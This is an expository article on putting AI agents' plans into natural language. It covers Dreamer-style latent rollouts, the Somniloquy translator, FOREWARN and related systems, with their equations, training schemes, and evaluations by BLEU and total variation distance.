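# How agents put their planned future into words: latent plans, symbolic plans and plans written by language models

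## Plans, predicted states and why actions alone are not enough

Plan verbalisation means stating an artificial agent's plan in natural language before the agent carries it out. The agent may be a household robot, a self-driving car or a program that plays a video game. A full statement covers what the agent will do and what it predicts the world will look like as a result. How hard this is depends mostly on the form of the plan. A plan written in symbols or English is already close to a sentence. But many agents plan by predicting future situations inside a neural network, which represents each situation as a long list of numbers. Stating these plans requires a component that translates the numbers into words.

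### Agents, observations and world models

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever those actions affect. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and responds with an action. Its policy is the function that maps its current state to its next action. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. The environment also returns a reward, a number that scores the result, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward.

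A single observation rarely shows an agent the full state of its environment. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) had an agent swing up a pole on a cart filmed by a fixed camera. The cart can roll out of view, and the image then shows neither its position nor its speed. Researchers call such an environment partially observable and describe it with two probability functions. The transition function gives the probability that the true state *s* becomes *s′* after action *a*. The emission function gives the probability of observing *x* when the true state is *s*. The agent receives only *x*, so to act well it needs some memory from which to estimate *s*.

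A world model is a learned model that predicts how the environment changes when the agent acts. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today". Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, distinguishes explicit from implicit world models. An explicit model has a transition function that one can query with a state and an action to get the next state. In an implicit model, the predictive knowledge is part of a representation or a policy and can't be run forward by itself. Only an explicit model produces a sequence of future states for a translator to translate.

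### How Dreamer imagines a future

The best-known explicit world models belong to Dreamer, a family of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and various co-workers. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third generation in full. The core of this generation is a recurrent state-space model, a design that goes back to the 2018 paper. Somniloquy, a 2026 system that puts an agent's imagined future into words, builds on this third generation.

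Dreamer summarises the situation in a latent state, a vector that a person cannot read directly. The vector has two parts. The first, *h*, is deterministic. A recurrent network computes it from the previous latent state and the last action:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1},\, z_{t-1},\, a_{t-1})$$

The same inputs always give the same *h*, which serves as the agent's memory. The second part, *z*, is stochastic, meaning that the model draws it at random from a probability distribution. This lets *z* represent whatever the past does not determine.

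Hafner and colleagues found in 2018 that planning suffered when the model lacked either a deterministic or a random part. A purely deterministic model cannot represent the fact that several futures are possible, and a planner easily exploits its mistakes. A purely random model has trouble retaining a fact for more than a few steps, because the fact has to be carried through a new random draw at each step. Training could in principle shrink the randomness to zero for the facts worth keeping, but in practice it may never find that solution.

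There are two ways to estimate *z*, and the difference between them matters for everything that follows. When an observation $x_t$ is available, an encoder uses it together with the memory:

$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

When there is no observation, a second network, the dynamics predictor, has to make do with the memory alone:

$$\hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

In the technical literature, the estimate made with an observation is called the posterior and the estimate made without one the prior. During training, the model computes both distributions at each step of recorded experience and measures the gap between them. One term of the training loss moves the predictor towards the encoder's estimate, and another, with a tenth of the weight, moves the encoder towards states that are easier to predict. On their own, these terms could remove all information from the latent state,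 since a constant is the easiest thing to predict. To prevent this, both terms switch off once the gap is small enough, and a decoder has to reconstruct the observation from *h* and *z*, which forces the vector to contain information about the image. Other networks predict the reward and whether the episode will continue.

With these parts in place, the model can generate a rollout, a sequence of future states and actions imagined without acting in the environment:

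1. The encoder turns the latest real observation into a starting latent state.
2. The policy picks an action from that state.
3. The recurrent network computes the next *h*.
4. The dynamics predictor draws the next *z* from *h*, with no observation to help it.
5. The new pair goes back to step 2.

The third generation of Dreamer repeats the loop for 16 steps. Because *z* is drawn at random, two rollouts from the same starting point may predict different futures. When the agent acts in its environment, every new image corrects *z*. The memory *h* is corrected only indirectly, through the *z* that the network feeds into it, as *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) points out for a model of the same type. During a rollout there are no new images, so neither *z* nor *h* is corrected.

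A latent plan is a rollout taken as a statement of what the agent will do and which latent states it expects to reach. DreamerV3 uses rollouts to train its policy, then takes each action directly from the policy without looking ahead. Its latent plan is therefore a forecast of its own behaviour. PlaNet, the 2018 agent, chose actions by trying out many candidate sequences in the world model and repeatedly refining those with the highest predicted reward. It carried out only the first action of the best sequence, then searched again from scratch after the next observation. Neither agent is committed to the later steps of a rollout, so it may act differently from a sentence that describes them.

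Without observations to correct them, imagined states lose information about obstacles, as Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) found in a driving simulator in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*. They trained a small classifier to tell from the latent state whether an obstacle lay ahead. On states estimated with an observation, its AUC was 0.85. The AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random case with an obstacle above a random case without one, so guessing scores 0.5. On imagined states it fell to 0.79 after one step and 0.71 after fifteen. Without the obstacle coordinates that the simulator could supply, the car avoided no obstacles. The planner's measure of uncertainty, the disagreement among five prediction networks, was no use as a warning either, with an AUC of 0.52.

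This result comes from one trained model and 200 driving sequences. The classifier was also trained only on observed states, so part of the decline may come from applying it to unfamiliar vectors. Kwon and colleagues reply that a fixed mismatch would lower the score by the same amount at every depth, whereas the score keeps falling. That is suggestive, but the mismatch could also grow with depth. If the loss is real, it limits plan verbalisation, because a translator that reads only the imagined states cannot mention an obstacle those states no longer represent. At best, it can accurately describe a plan that treats the road as empty.

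Newer world models predict much more. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. One component compresses video frames into vectors, and the transformer predicts the next vectors from past ones and from the actions. Dreamer 4 learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded play of the video game Minecraft. A human player could complete 14 of 16 tasks inside the model's imagined game, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. An agent that practised only in this imagined game found diamonds in the real one in 0.7% of hour-long attempts. Finding them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The imagined game stays consistent over 9.6 seconds of context, but items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or change.

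Hafner and colleagues also turn Dreamer 4's rollouts back into video. Words are still useful because video shows every surface without marking what is important, so a person would have to watch each rollout to find the one thing that matters. Some world models also have no decoder to produce images, and Oh treats the decoder as optional.

### What "wipe the table" leaves out

The actions are the easy part of a latent plan to put into words, since an action usually has a name or a known physical meaning. *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026), which presents Somniloquy, uses the example of a household robot to explain why actions alone are not enough. If the robot says only that it plans to "wipe the table", its owner cannot tell whether it expects to find objects on the table, what it would do with them, what sort of dirt it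 expects, or whether it has picked the right cleaning tool. The same words could describe a rollout in which the robot puts a glass on the shelf before wiping or one in which the glass ends up on the floor.

Describing the actions in more detail does not solve this problem, because even a complete list of arm movements would leave out the glass. The owner fills in the missing states from their own picture of the room, and if that picture differs from the one in the world model, the statement sounds fine but misleads them. This matters little in a small game with the whole board in view, because everyone can work out what "move right" leads to. It is serious in the other cases that Barker and Leonetti raise, such as the dose of medicine a hospital robot is about to give a patient, or the possessions a robot told to "clean the room" is about to throw away. In those cases, the owner has to know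 the expected result before the robot moves.

Predicted states can come from three sources. A learned world model generates them from what it learned from recorded interaction. A symbolic planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions, derives them from a hand-written list of each action's conditions and effects, usually in a notation called PDDL. A large language model writes them as text along with the rest of its plan. A prediction is grounded if it comes from a model trained on recorded results of actions in the environment concerned. Dreamer's predictions are grounded because its world model is trained on such records. A language model's predictions are not grounded unless it has also been trained on them, and this lack of grounding is Barker and Leonetti's main objection to plans written by language models. The reliability of predictions derived from a hand-written list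 depends on whether its author knew the environment.

### Plans, reasons and reports

Stating a plan differs from giving reasons for it, and the older research is mostly about reasons. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. They turned the remarks into a set of sentence rules and trained a network to translate a move, along with the board before and after it, into a matching sentence. The network chose the correct rule in 69% to 80% of test cases, depending on the map, while always choosing the most common rule was correct in at most 20%. Human judges found these sentences more satisfying than the output of a robot that only stated "I will move right".

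In a second study, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a network on players' own explanations of their moves. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while the player explained it. The network learned to generate similar explanations, for example that the frog went right because there were cars to its left and in front of it. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that such rationales "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process". The network receives the board, the frog's position, the last move and the number of lives left, but nothing from the agent's own calculation of which move was worth more, so it produces the reason a person might have had.

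A statement of what will happen claims less than a reason does and is easier to check, since one can wait and see. The two overlap, however. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) explains why an agent acted by recovering the sequence of events it expected, and cites an estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations refer to intentions in this way. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) present a system that shows users how the world would have had to differ for the agent to prefer another action, which significantly improved users' understanding of the policy. Both papers build reasons out of states, which suggests that translated plans could later supply material for explanations.

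*I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents RONAR, a system that narrates what a home robot has done. RONAR takes in camera images, joint readings and the status of the robot's task planner, picks out the moments when something changes, and has a language model describe them to the user. Participants in a user study rated its narrations 4.5 out of 5 overall. RONAR also gives the order of sub-goals, including those still to come, along with the current one and how earlier ones turned out. It leaves out the expected outcomes of low-level actions, and Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to infer these for every action. For example, a user hears that the cup goes into the sink next, but not what the sink is expected to look like afterwards.

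### Three ways for a stated plan to fail

A stated plan can go wrong in its wording, its forecast or its execution, and each is measured separately. A translation is faithful if the text matches the plan's content, even if the plan is wrong about the world. Prediction accuracy is how closely the predicted states match what happens when the agent executes the plan. Plan adherence is how closely the agent's later actions match its stated plan.

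Suppose a robot announces that it will put the cup on the shelf and wipe the table, which will then be dry.

- **Only the translation fails.** The rollout ended with a wet table, and the translator got one word wrong. The robot moves the cup and wipes, and the table is wet, just as the world model predicted.
- **Only the prediction fails.** The rollout ended with a dry table, and the sentence reports it correctly. The robot does everything it announced, but the cloth was soaked, which the world model had missed, and the table is wet.
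- **Only adherence fails.** The sentence matches the rollout, and the rollout is right: had the robot gone through with it, the cup would be on the shelf and the table dry. After the next camera image, however, the policy picks other actions, and the robot wipes around the cup. This may even be the better course, if the image showed somebody reaching for the cup, but it is not what the owner was told.

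In the first two cases the owner hears the same sentence and finds the same wet table, so comparing the words with the outcome cannot show whether the error came from the translator or the world model. Barker and Leonetti acknowledge this limit in their own evaluation. Errors can also cancel out. If the rollout ends with a wet table, the translator writes "dry" by mistake, and the table does end up dry, the announcement is correct even though both components were wrong.

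## Training a translator together with the world model

Somniloquy adds a translator to DreamerV3. The translator turns a rollout into a short English description of what the agent will do and what will happen as a result. Barker and Leonetti named the system after the word for talking in one's sleep because planning in Dreamer's latent space is called dreaming. They train the translator at the same time as the world model, on pairs from recorded experience. Each pair matches a sequence of latent states with a description of what actually happened during that sequence.

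### From latent states to words

The design comes from machine translation, with latent states as the source language and English as the target. The input is a sequence of *M* latent states, $s_0$ to $s_{M-1}$, each consisting of the memory *h* and the random part *z*. In the translation tests *M* is 16, to match the length of Dreamer's own rollouts. A linear layer multiplies each latent state by a matrix of learned weights, which gives a vector of a fixed size:

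$$s'_m = W s_m + b$$

This layer processes each state on its own. The next component, a transformer encoder, computes a new vector for every position in the sequence and can draw on all the other positions to do so:

$$\epsilon_{0:M} = T_{\text{enc}}(s'_{0:M})$$

The translator is separate from Dreamer's encoder, which processes images. The translator has to consider several latent states together because many events only show up as a difference between states. For example, one state may represent a glass on a shelf, but to write that the robot put it there, the translator also needs an earlier state with the glass still on the table.

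A transformer decoder then writes the description one word at a time, up to a maximum length. At each position *n* it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, based on the encoder's vectors and the words so far, and draws the next word from that distribution:

$$l_n \sim T_{\text{dec}}(l_n \mid \epsilon_{0:M},\, l_{<n})$$

The translator has to recover the actions from the latent states, since it gets no separate list of them. This is possible because the recurrent network uses each action to compute the next *h*.

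### What training minimises

The translation loss is a cross-entropy, which is low when the decoder gives the words of the correct description a high probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trans}} = -\sum_{n} \log T_{\text{dec}}(l_n \mid \epsilon_{0:M},\, l_{<n})$$

Here $l_n$ is the *n*th word of the correct description. If the description has ten words and the decoder gives each of them a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 1.05. If the probability of one word falls to 0.01, the loss rises to about 5.55, whether that word is "the" or "wet".

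During training, the decoder is given the correct earlier words instead of its own, a method called teacher forcing. When it later describes a plan, it has to build on the words it has already written, so an early mistake can lead to others. If it writes that the robot picks up a cup when the plan contains a plate, the rest of the sentence will probably be about a cup too.

The combined loss adds the translation loss to Dreamer's own, in which $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ covers observations, rewards and episode endings, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ are the two terms that bring the predictor and the encoder together:

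$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_{\text{pred}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \beta_{\text{dyn}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + \beta_{\text{rep}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{trans}}$$

Barker and Leonetti chose a weight of 10 because it gave the translation loss a similar order of magnitude to the reconstruction loss. They leave the effect of other weights to later work, but it could be considerable. A very small weight would leave the world model almost unaffected by the translator, while a very large one might make the model's states easier to describe but less accurate about the environment.

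### The algorithm step by step

Like Dreamer, Somniloquy alternates between acting and training. While the agent acts:

1. The environment returns a reward, an observation and a flag for whether the episode continues. The simulator also supplies the true state of the environment, such as the positions of objects.
2. The recurrent network computes *h* from the previous latent state and action.
3. Dreamer's encoder estimates *z* from *h* and the observation.
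4. The policy picks an action from *h* and *z*.
5. The program saves all of this, including the true state, in a store of past experience called the replay buffer.

While the world model trains:

6. The program samples a batch of recorded sequences from the replay buffer.
7. The world model computes the latent states for these sequences, along with Dreamer's three losses.
8. The program cuts the latent states and the true states into matching blocks of *M* steps.
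9. The narrator, the source of the training sentences, turns each block of true states into a description.
10. The translator processes the matching block of latent states.
11. The translation loss measures how far the translator's output is from the narrator's description.
12. One update adjusts the world model and the translator together to reduce the combined loss.

The translator trains on many pairs of latent states and descriptions, each pair taken from the same stretch of recorded experience. It learns the connection from these pairs, so nobody has to work out what any number in a latent state means.

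The problem with step 3 is that the translator trains on latent states based on observed images but then has to translate imagined ones, because a plan has no images after its starting point. The same mismatch may have lowered the scores of Kwon and colleagues' obstacle classifier.

Training the translator on imagined states as well would teach it to correct the world model instead of reporting what the model imagines. Suppose the world model imagines that a glass stays on the shelf, but in the recording it falls. The narrator describes the recording, so the translator would learn to write "the glass falls" for latent states in which it does not. Its descriptions might come true more often, but they would no longer be faithful to the plan. Somniloquy largely avoids this by pairing descriptions only with observed states.

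### The narrator sets the limits of the translation

Somniloquy does not depend on any particular kind of narrator. People could describe what the agent did, or a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, could do so. For their experiments, Barker and Leonetti wrote rules for each environment to turn the simulator's true states into sentences. The designer decides what the sentences cover and in how much detail. In a grid world where they used translations to reward an agent for reaching goals stated in words, the sentences covered only which objects the agent went to and whether it had moved.

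The true state only supplies the correct answers during training and is never an input to the world model, the policy or the translator, so the finished agent can state its plans without a simulator or a narrator. This is essential for a robot in a real home, where no program tracks the position of every object. However, all of the experiments took place in simulation, so they don't show whether a translator trained there could read latent states that come from a real camera.

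The narrator also determines the decoder's vocabulary. Barker and Leonetti give each word the narrator can produce its own number, and the decoder chooses among these numbers. If the narrator's rules don't include the word "cracked", the decoder cannot write it, even if the latent state clearly represents a crack in the glass.

Omissions are more serious than missing words because the owner cannot detect them. If a narrator reports every object the robot picks up but none that it knocks over, the translator learns to describe a falling glass with a sentence that leaves the glass out. The owner then hears "I will wipe the table" and cannot tell whether the plan will break the glass. To prevent this, whoever writes the narrator's rules has to anticipate everything the owner might object to. Whoever lists the actions and effects for a symbolic planner faces a similar demand, but a gap in that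 list damages the prediction itself, not just the description.

A person could notice the falling glass without any rule, but describing every block would take a long time. Training in the video game Crafter, one of the test environments, ran for about 250,000 steps, or about 15,600 blocks of 16. At half a minute per description, one person would need 130 hours to describe each block once. A vision-language model would be faster, but it would make mistakes, and the translator would learn to repeat them.

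Some systems connect imagined futures to language without a component that describes them in words. *Grounded World Model* (2026) builds a robot's world model inside the latent space of an existing video-language model, which can already measure how well a clip matches a text. The world model learns to predict the vectors of the coming video clip, without language labels. A fixed calculation then compares the imagined future with a task description, which is enough to choose between candidate plans. The system can score a sentence it is given, such as "the cup is on the shelf", but it does not produce the sentence itself.

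Barker and Leonetti also mention a concurrent system that fine-tunes a pretrained vision-language model to translate the latent states of a Dreamer world model. This translator gets most of its vocabulary from pretraining, but it has orders of magnitude more parameters than Somniloquy's. Its world model is trained beforehand and kept fixed, whereas Somniloquy trains the translator and world model together.

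### Comparing the words with what happens

It is hard to measure how well the translator works because nobody has the correct description of a latent plan. Writing one would require knowing what the latent states represent, which is the problem the translator is meant to solve. Barker and Leonetti instead translate a plan, execute it in the simulator, have the narrator describe what happened, and compare the two texts. As with the wet table, a mismatch could come from either the translator or the world model.

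This works best in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. Barker and Leonetti used two:

- **Crafter** is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent gathers resources, makes tools and tries to survive, and it earns a reward for each new achievement. The game normally generates a new world for each episode, but here the world stayed the same throughout a training run.
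- **AI2-THOR** is a three-dimensional home simulator with realistic graphics. The agent was in a kitchen and earned a reward the first time it picked up each object.

They trained with five random seeds in each environment and ran 15 evaluation episodes at set intervals during training. In each episode, the agent translated a 16-step plan, executed it, and repeated this until the episode ended or the world model predicted that it would.

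The score for each pair of texts was BLEU-4, from a family of measures that Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), proposed as a quick and cheap stand-in for human judges of machine translation. BLEU-4 counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference text, which in this case is the narration. Let $p_n$ be the proportion of *n*-word sequences in the translation that also occur in the reference. A sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so a translator cannot raise its score by repeating "the". *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the formula as:

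$$\text{BLEU-4} = \text{BP} \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

BP is a brevity penalty. It equals 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference, and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise, where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* is the length of the translation. Identical texts score 1, and texts that share no four-word sequence score 0 under this formula, even if they share many single words.

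If a narration reads "I will wipe the table and it will be dry" and the translation differs only in ending with "wet", nine of ten single words match, as do eight of nine pairs, seven of eight triples and six of seven sequences of four. The product of these fractions is 0.6, and its fourth root gives a BLEU-4 score of 0.88. If the only error is instead "chair" for "table", the score is 0.66, because a wrong word in the middle interrupts more sequences than one at the end. The score depends on where an error occurs, regardless of how important it is. A high average therefore shows that the texts are similar, but not that they agree on the outcome the owner cares about.

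Barker and Leonetti plot the scores over training. In Crafter, they describe translation performance as consistently high, even though the translator has to adapt as the latent states and the policy change. In AI2-THOR, the score was lower and varied more over about 400,000 steps. The translation loss was also higher there, which suggests that the kitchen is harder to translate. Other machine translation measures gave similar results.

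Because the evaluation used imagined states, the Crafter result also suggests that the mismatch between training and use does little harm over 16 steps in a familiar, deterministic world. Barker and Leonetti did not test longer plans, in which errors would have more time to build up.

Two features of the set-up probably raise the scores. The Crafter world never changed within a run, so the translator was tested in the same world it had trained in. A rule-based narrator is also likely to repeat phrases, so descriptions of different events can share many word sequences. A decoder that ignored the latent states and always wrote the most frequent narration might score fairly well. Ehsan and colleagues compared their Frogger sentences with a baseline of this kind. The plotted curves for Somniloquy compare only two versions of Somniloquy, so they do not show how much of the score depends on reading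 the plan.

### Plans with more than one possible outcome

When the environment is random, even a perfect description of a perfect plan will often fail to match what happens. If an action is equally likely to move the agent north or east, each rollout contains only one of these outcomes, and it will be the wrong one half the time. Barker and Leonetti therefore compare frequencies in such environments. They built one in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. The agent has to reach a goal, and teleporters move it at random to one of a set of fixed locations. From each starting state, they sampled 30 plans, translated them, and counted how often the translations mentioned each destination.

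They then measured how far these frequencies were from the true probabilities with the total variation distance. For two probability distributions *P* and *Q* over the same outcomes, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{TVD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Suppose a teleporter has two equally likely destinations, and 18 of the 30 translated plans end at one and 12 at the other. The estimated probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the true ones are both 0.5, so the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.10.

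This looks like a small error by the world model or the translator, but it may not be an error at all. Thirty tosses of a fair coin rarely produce exactly 15 heads, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 comes up about 36% of the time. If the world model and the translator were both perfect, the distance would still average

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\binom{30}{15}2^{-30} \approx 0.07$$

from sampling alone. With four equally likely destinations, this minimum rises to about 0.13. It also rises if some of the 30 plans never enter the teleporter: with 20 that do, the average for two destinations is about 0.09. Averaging over more episodes does not help, because distances are never negative and so cannot cancel out. More plans from each starting state would help, and 300 would bring the figure for two destinations down to about 0.02.

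Barker and Leonetti conclude that the translations capture the true probabilities "somewhat accurately". They attribute the remaining difference to the world model or the translator and leave finding out which to later work. Sampling is a third possible cause. Its share of the difference can be calculated in advance, and should be subtracted before anyone looks for faults in the world model or the translator.

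The experiment also shows that, in an unpredictable environment, a user would need to see a summary of many rollouts to learn that the agent might not end up where a single rollout predicts. One translated rollout reads like a firm announcement even if the world model gives it only a 50% chance.

### Letting the words reshape the latent states

Training works backwards from a loss, calculating how each weight in the network contributed to it. For the translation loss, this calculation can stop at the translator's input, so that only the translator changes and the latent states are those of an ordinary Dreamer agent. By default, Somniloquy instead continues the calculation into the world model, which then also changes, towards latent states that are easier to translate.

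The contents of a latent state depend on the losses used to train it. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), a latent state that only has to reconstruct observations may preserve irrelevant detail, while training on reward preserves more of what planning needs but may lose information that matters for other tasks. Adding a translation loss encourages the state to keep whatever the narrator mentions. For example, a key that covers a few pixels has little effect on the reconstruction loss, so the world model could lose track of it. If the narrator keeps mentioning the key, losing track of it raises the translation loss.

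Research on what agents know also provides a good argument for keeping the translator's training from changing the agent. *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020) placed agents in a simulated room with objects of up to 50 shapes and 10 colours. The agents earned a reward for visiting each object, and some also learned to predict their future observations. A separate network then answered questions from an agent's internal state, for example about the colour of the chair near the table. Training this network did not affect the agent, so a correct answer was evidence that the agent had retained the fact through exploring and predicting, rather than through training on the questions.

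In Somniloquy, then, the blocked version shows what a Dreamer world model represents by itself, and the default version shows what it represents after being shaped for description. A researcher studying ordinary Dreamer agents needs the blocked version. The owner of a household robot is better off with a world model that keeps track of the glass, whatever made it do so. However, the policy may ignore a fact that is in the latent state only because training the narrator put it there. The description would then be a poor guide to why the robot chose its actions, but it could still correctly forecast what happens to the glass.

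Barker and Leonetti trained both versions in all three environments and found that they translated about equally well in Crafter and AI2-THOR. Their rewards did not differ significantly in Crafter, but the default version appeared to earn more, and more consistently, in AI2-THOR, and its results varied less in the teleporter environment. The default version may have had the harder translation task in AI2-THOR, because an agent that earns more reward has probably seen more of the kitchen, which gives its translator more kinds of situation to learn.

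The comparison of rewards is not quite even, because the default version's world model learns from descriptions written with full knowledge of the simulator's state, while the blocked version's world model has only its observations and rewards. In AI2-THOR, the agent earned its reward by picking up new objects, a task Barker and Leonetti chose so that the narrator would have a variety of objects to write about. Part of the gain may therefore come from extra labels for the things that the task rewards. An equally detailed signal without words might help just as much.

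### World models that take in language

Two other systems, Dynalang and DLLM, bring language into a Dreamer-style world model much more directly. Neither translates plans, but both come close enough to show what translating them would require.

*Learning to Model the World With Language* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2024) presents Dynalang, an agent that observes language as well as images. At every time step it receives one image and one token, which is a word or part of a word. The encoder compresses both into *z*, and the decoder learns to reconstruct both. The world model also learns to predict the next latent state, so it learns to use what people say when that improves its predictions. For example, after the words "the bottle is in the living room", it can better predict what the agent will see there.

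Lin and colleagues tested this in HomeGrid, a simulated house in which the agent finds objects, tidies them away and opens bins. Some agents received only their instructions, and others also received hints about where things were, how to open a bin, or when to turn around. Dynalang scored higher with every kind of hint than with instructions alone. R2D2, an agent without a world model, got worse as the language became more varied.

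Dynalang's decoder produces words as well as images, so one can run a rollout and read the words from the imagined states. Lin and colleagues did this with a version trained only on short stories, giving it the first 50 tokens of a story and sampling the next ten. One continuation was "She wanted to climb down the hill", and another from the same opening was "She thought it would be fun banana scary, andffy". Better training would presumably make the text more fluent, but the words would still be a forecast of what the agent will hear, not a statement of its plan. If the agent is about to go the wrong way, they might be "no, turn around", which predicts someone else's remark and doesn't say where the agent is going.

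The distinction is not completely sharp. In one example, Dynalang had seen plates on the kitchen counter and then received the words "the plates are in the". Its world model predicted "kitchen" as the next word, which is a true statement about the house. If Dynalang heard a running commentary on its own behaviour during training, its predicted words might come to resemble a description of its plan. But at one token per step, a 16-step rollout would have room for only 16 tokens. The agent would also receive the commentary as an input and could come to rely on it when acting, whereas Somniloquy uses the narrator's sentences only as training targets.

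Dynalang can also answer questions about a simulated room called LangRoom. When asked "what color is the ball?", for example, the agent walks over to look and answers "it is blue". It chooses these words as actions, earning a reward of 1 for naming the right colour at the right moment and losing 0.1 for naming a wrong one. The answers depend on what the agent has seen, but they describe the present state of the room, not what the agent will do next.

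DLLM (Dreaming with Large Language Models), introduced in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (Liu, Huan and colleagues, 2025), uses language to guide exploration. A captioner, much like Somniloquy's narrator, describes how each observation differs from the one before. A separate model converts the caption into a sentence embedding, a vector that is close to the vectors of sentences with similar meanings, and the world model learns to predict this vector along with the next image. A large language model reads a description of the current situation and suggests goals, which also become vectors. When a predicted vector in a rollout is similar enough to a goal's vector, the agent receives an extra reward. The agent gets this reward only once per goal in each rollout, and the amount shrinks as the goal becomes familiar, so that the agent does not keep repeating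 an easy task.

In Crafter, DLLM with GPT-4 scored 26.4 after a million steps, against 14.5 for DreamerV3 and 16.4 for Dynalang. The method can work with imperfect suggestions, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that unreasonable goals can lead the agent into mistakes that take time to correct.

At each imagined step, DLLM predicts a vector that represents a sentence about what changes. Barker and Leonetti object that people cannot read sentence embeddings any more than they can read latent states. Printing the recorded caption with the closest vector at each step would give a rough account of the rollout. But this lookup could only repeat existing captions, and it might choose the wrong one, since the vector for "the glass is on the shelf" may be close to the vector for "the glass is on the floor". Liu and colleagues don't need the lookup, because their agent only has to know whether it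 is getting closer to a goal.

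## Connecting a pretrained language model to a robot's internal states

Somniloquy's translator learns all its English from the narrator's sentences. A pretrained language model can already write, so it only has to learn which words fit a robot's vectors. That takes fewer examples, so people can write them by hand, and the finished system can use words that weren't in the examples. Researchers have tried giving the language model three kinds of input: future states predicted by a world model, the robot's present state with its next actions, and a camera image with the next actions and a question. The input determines which component makes the prediction that the text describes.

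### Describing imagined states

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, built a system called FOREWARN for a robot arm whose policy can do a task in several ways but does not reliably pick the right one. The arm can lift a cup by the handle or by the rim, with a finger inside. If the cup holds water for a guest, it should use the handle. The policy is a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them into actions, so it can produce a different plan each time. It learned from 100 demonstrations per task and proposes 64 low-level actions at once, in a block called an action chunk. The chunk lists gripper positions, rotations and openings, but not what happens to the cup.

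A DreamerV3 world model supplies the missing outcomes. Wu and colleagues trained it on the demonstrations and on the policy's own attempts, 300 recordings per task in all, and kept another 50 for testing. The recordings include failures, because a world model that has only seen successes has no basis for predicting that a cup will fall over. They then froze the world model, so that nothing in the later training could change it. FOREWARN describes a candidate plan in five steps:

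1. Dreamer's encoder turns the current camera images into a latent state.
2. The world model runs through the 64 proposed actions and predicts a latent state for each step.
3. The program keeps 16 of these states, because neighbouring ones are nearly the same.
4. A linear layer like Somniloquy's, called the adapter, turns each state into a vector of the size that the language model uses for a word.
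5. The language model receives the 16 vectors along with a written prompt, and writes one sentence about what the robot does.

The language model is Llama 3.2, an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model from Meta. Wu and colleagues replaced its image-processing component with the world model and the adapter.

Retraining all 11 billion parameters on a few hundred recordings would be expensive and could damage what the model already knows. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, which leaves each original weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices, up to a fixed scale:

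$$W' = W + BA$$

Only *A* and *B* are trainable. Here they are 8 numbers wide, so a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which has 16.8 million weights, needs about 65,500 new ones. In total, training changed 0.27% of the model's parameters.

Wu and colleagues wrote the training narrations by hand. They wrote "the robot grasps the cup by the handle" rather than just "the robot grasps the cup" because the grip distinguishes a good plan from a bad one. As with Somniloquy, the narrator still limits what the system can report. Llama can write "cracked" even if no narration contains the word, but without examples of cracked cups it cannot learn which latent states the word fits.

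In training, Somniloquy pairs each description with states based on the observed images. In FOREWARN, the world model receives only the first image of a recording and predicts the rest from the recorded actions, while the narration describes what the cameras actually recorded. The language model can therefore learn to correct the world model's recognisable mistakes, which makes its sentences better forecasts of what will happen but less faithful translations of the world model's predictions.

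### With and without a world model

To test the narrations, Wu and colleagues judged by hand whether each one matched the correct description of what happened. They compared FOREWARN with four other versions on two tasks, picking up a cup and picking up a bag of crisps:

| What the language model received | Cup | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined latent states (FOREWARN) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
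| Latent states encoded from the real future | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| The current image and the actions, without a world model | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Images decoded from the imagined states (GPT-4o) | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Images of the real future (GPT-4o) | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The paper reports 30 test rollouts per task in one place and 50 in another. With either number, scores of 0.82 and 0.85 are too close to show a meaningful difference, but the drop from 0.82 to 0.37 is far too large to be chance.

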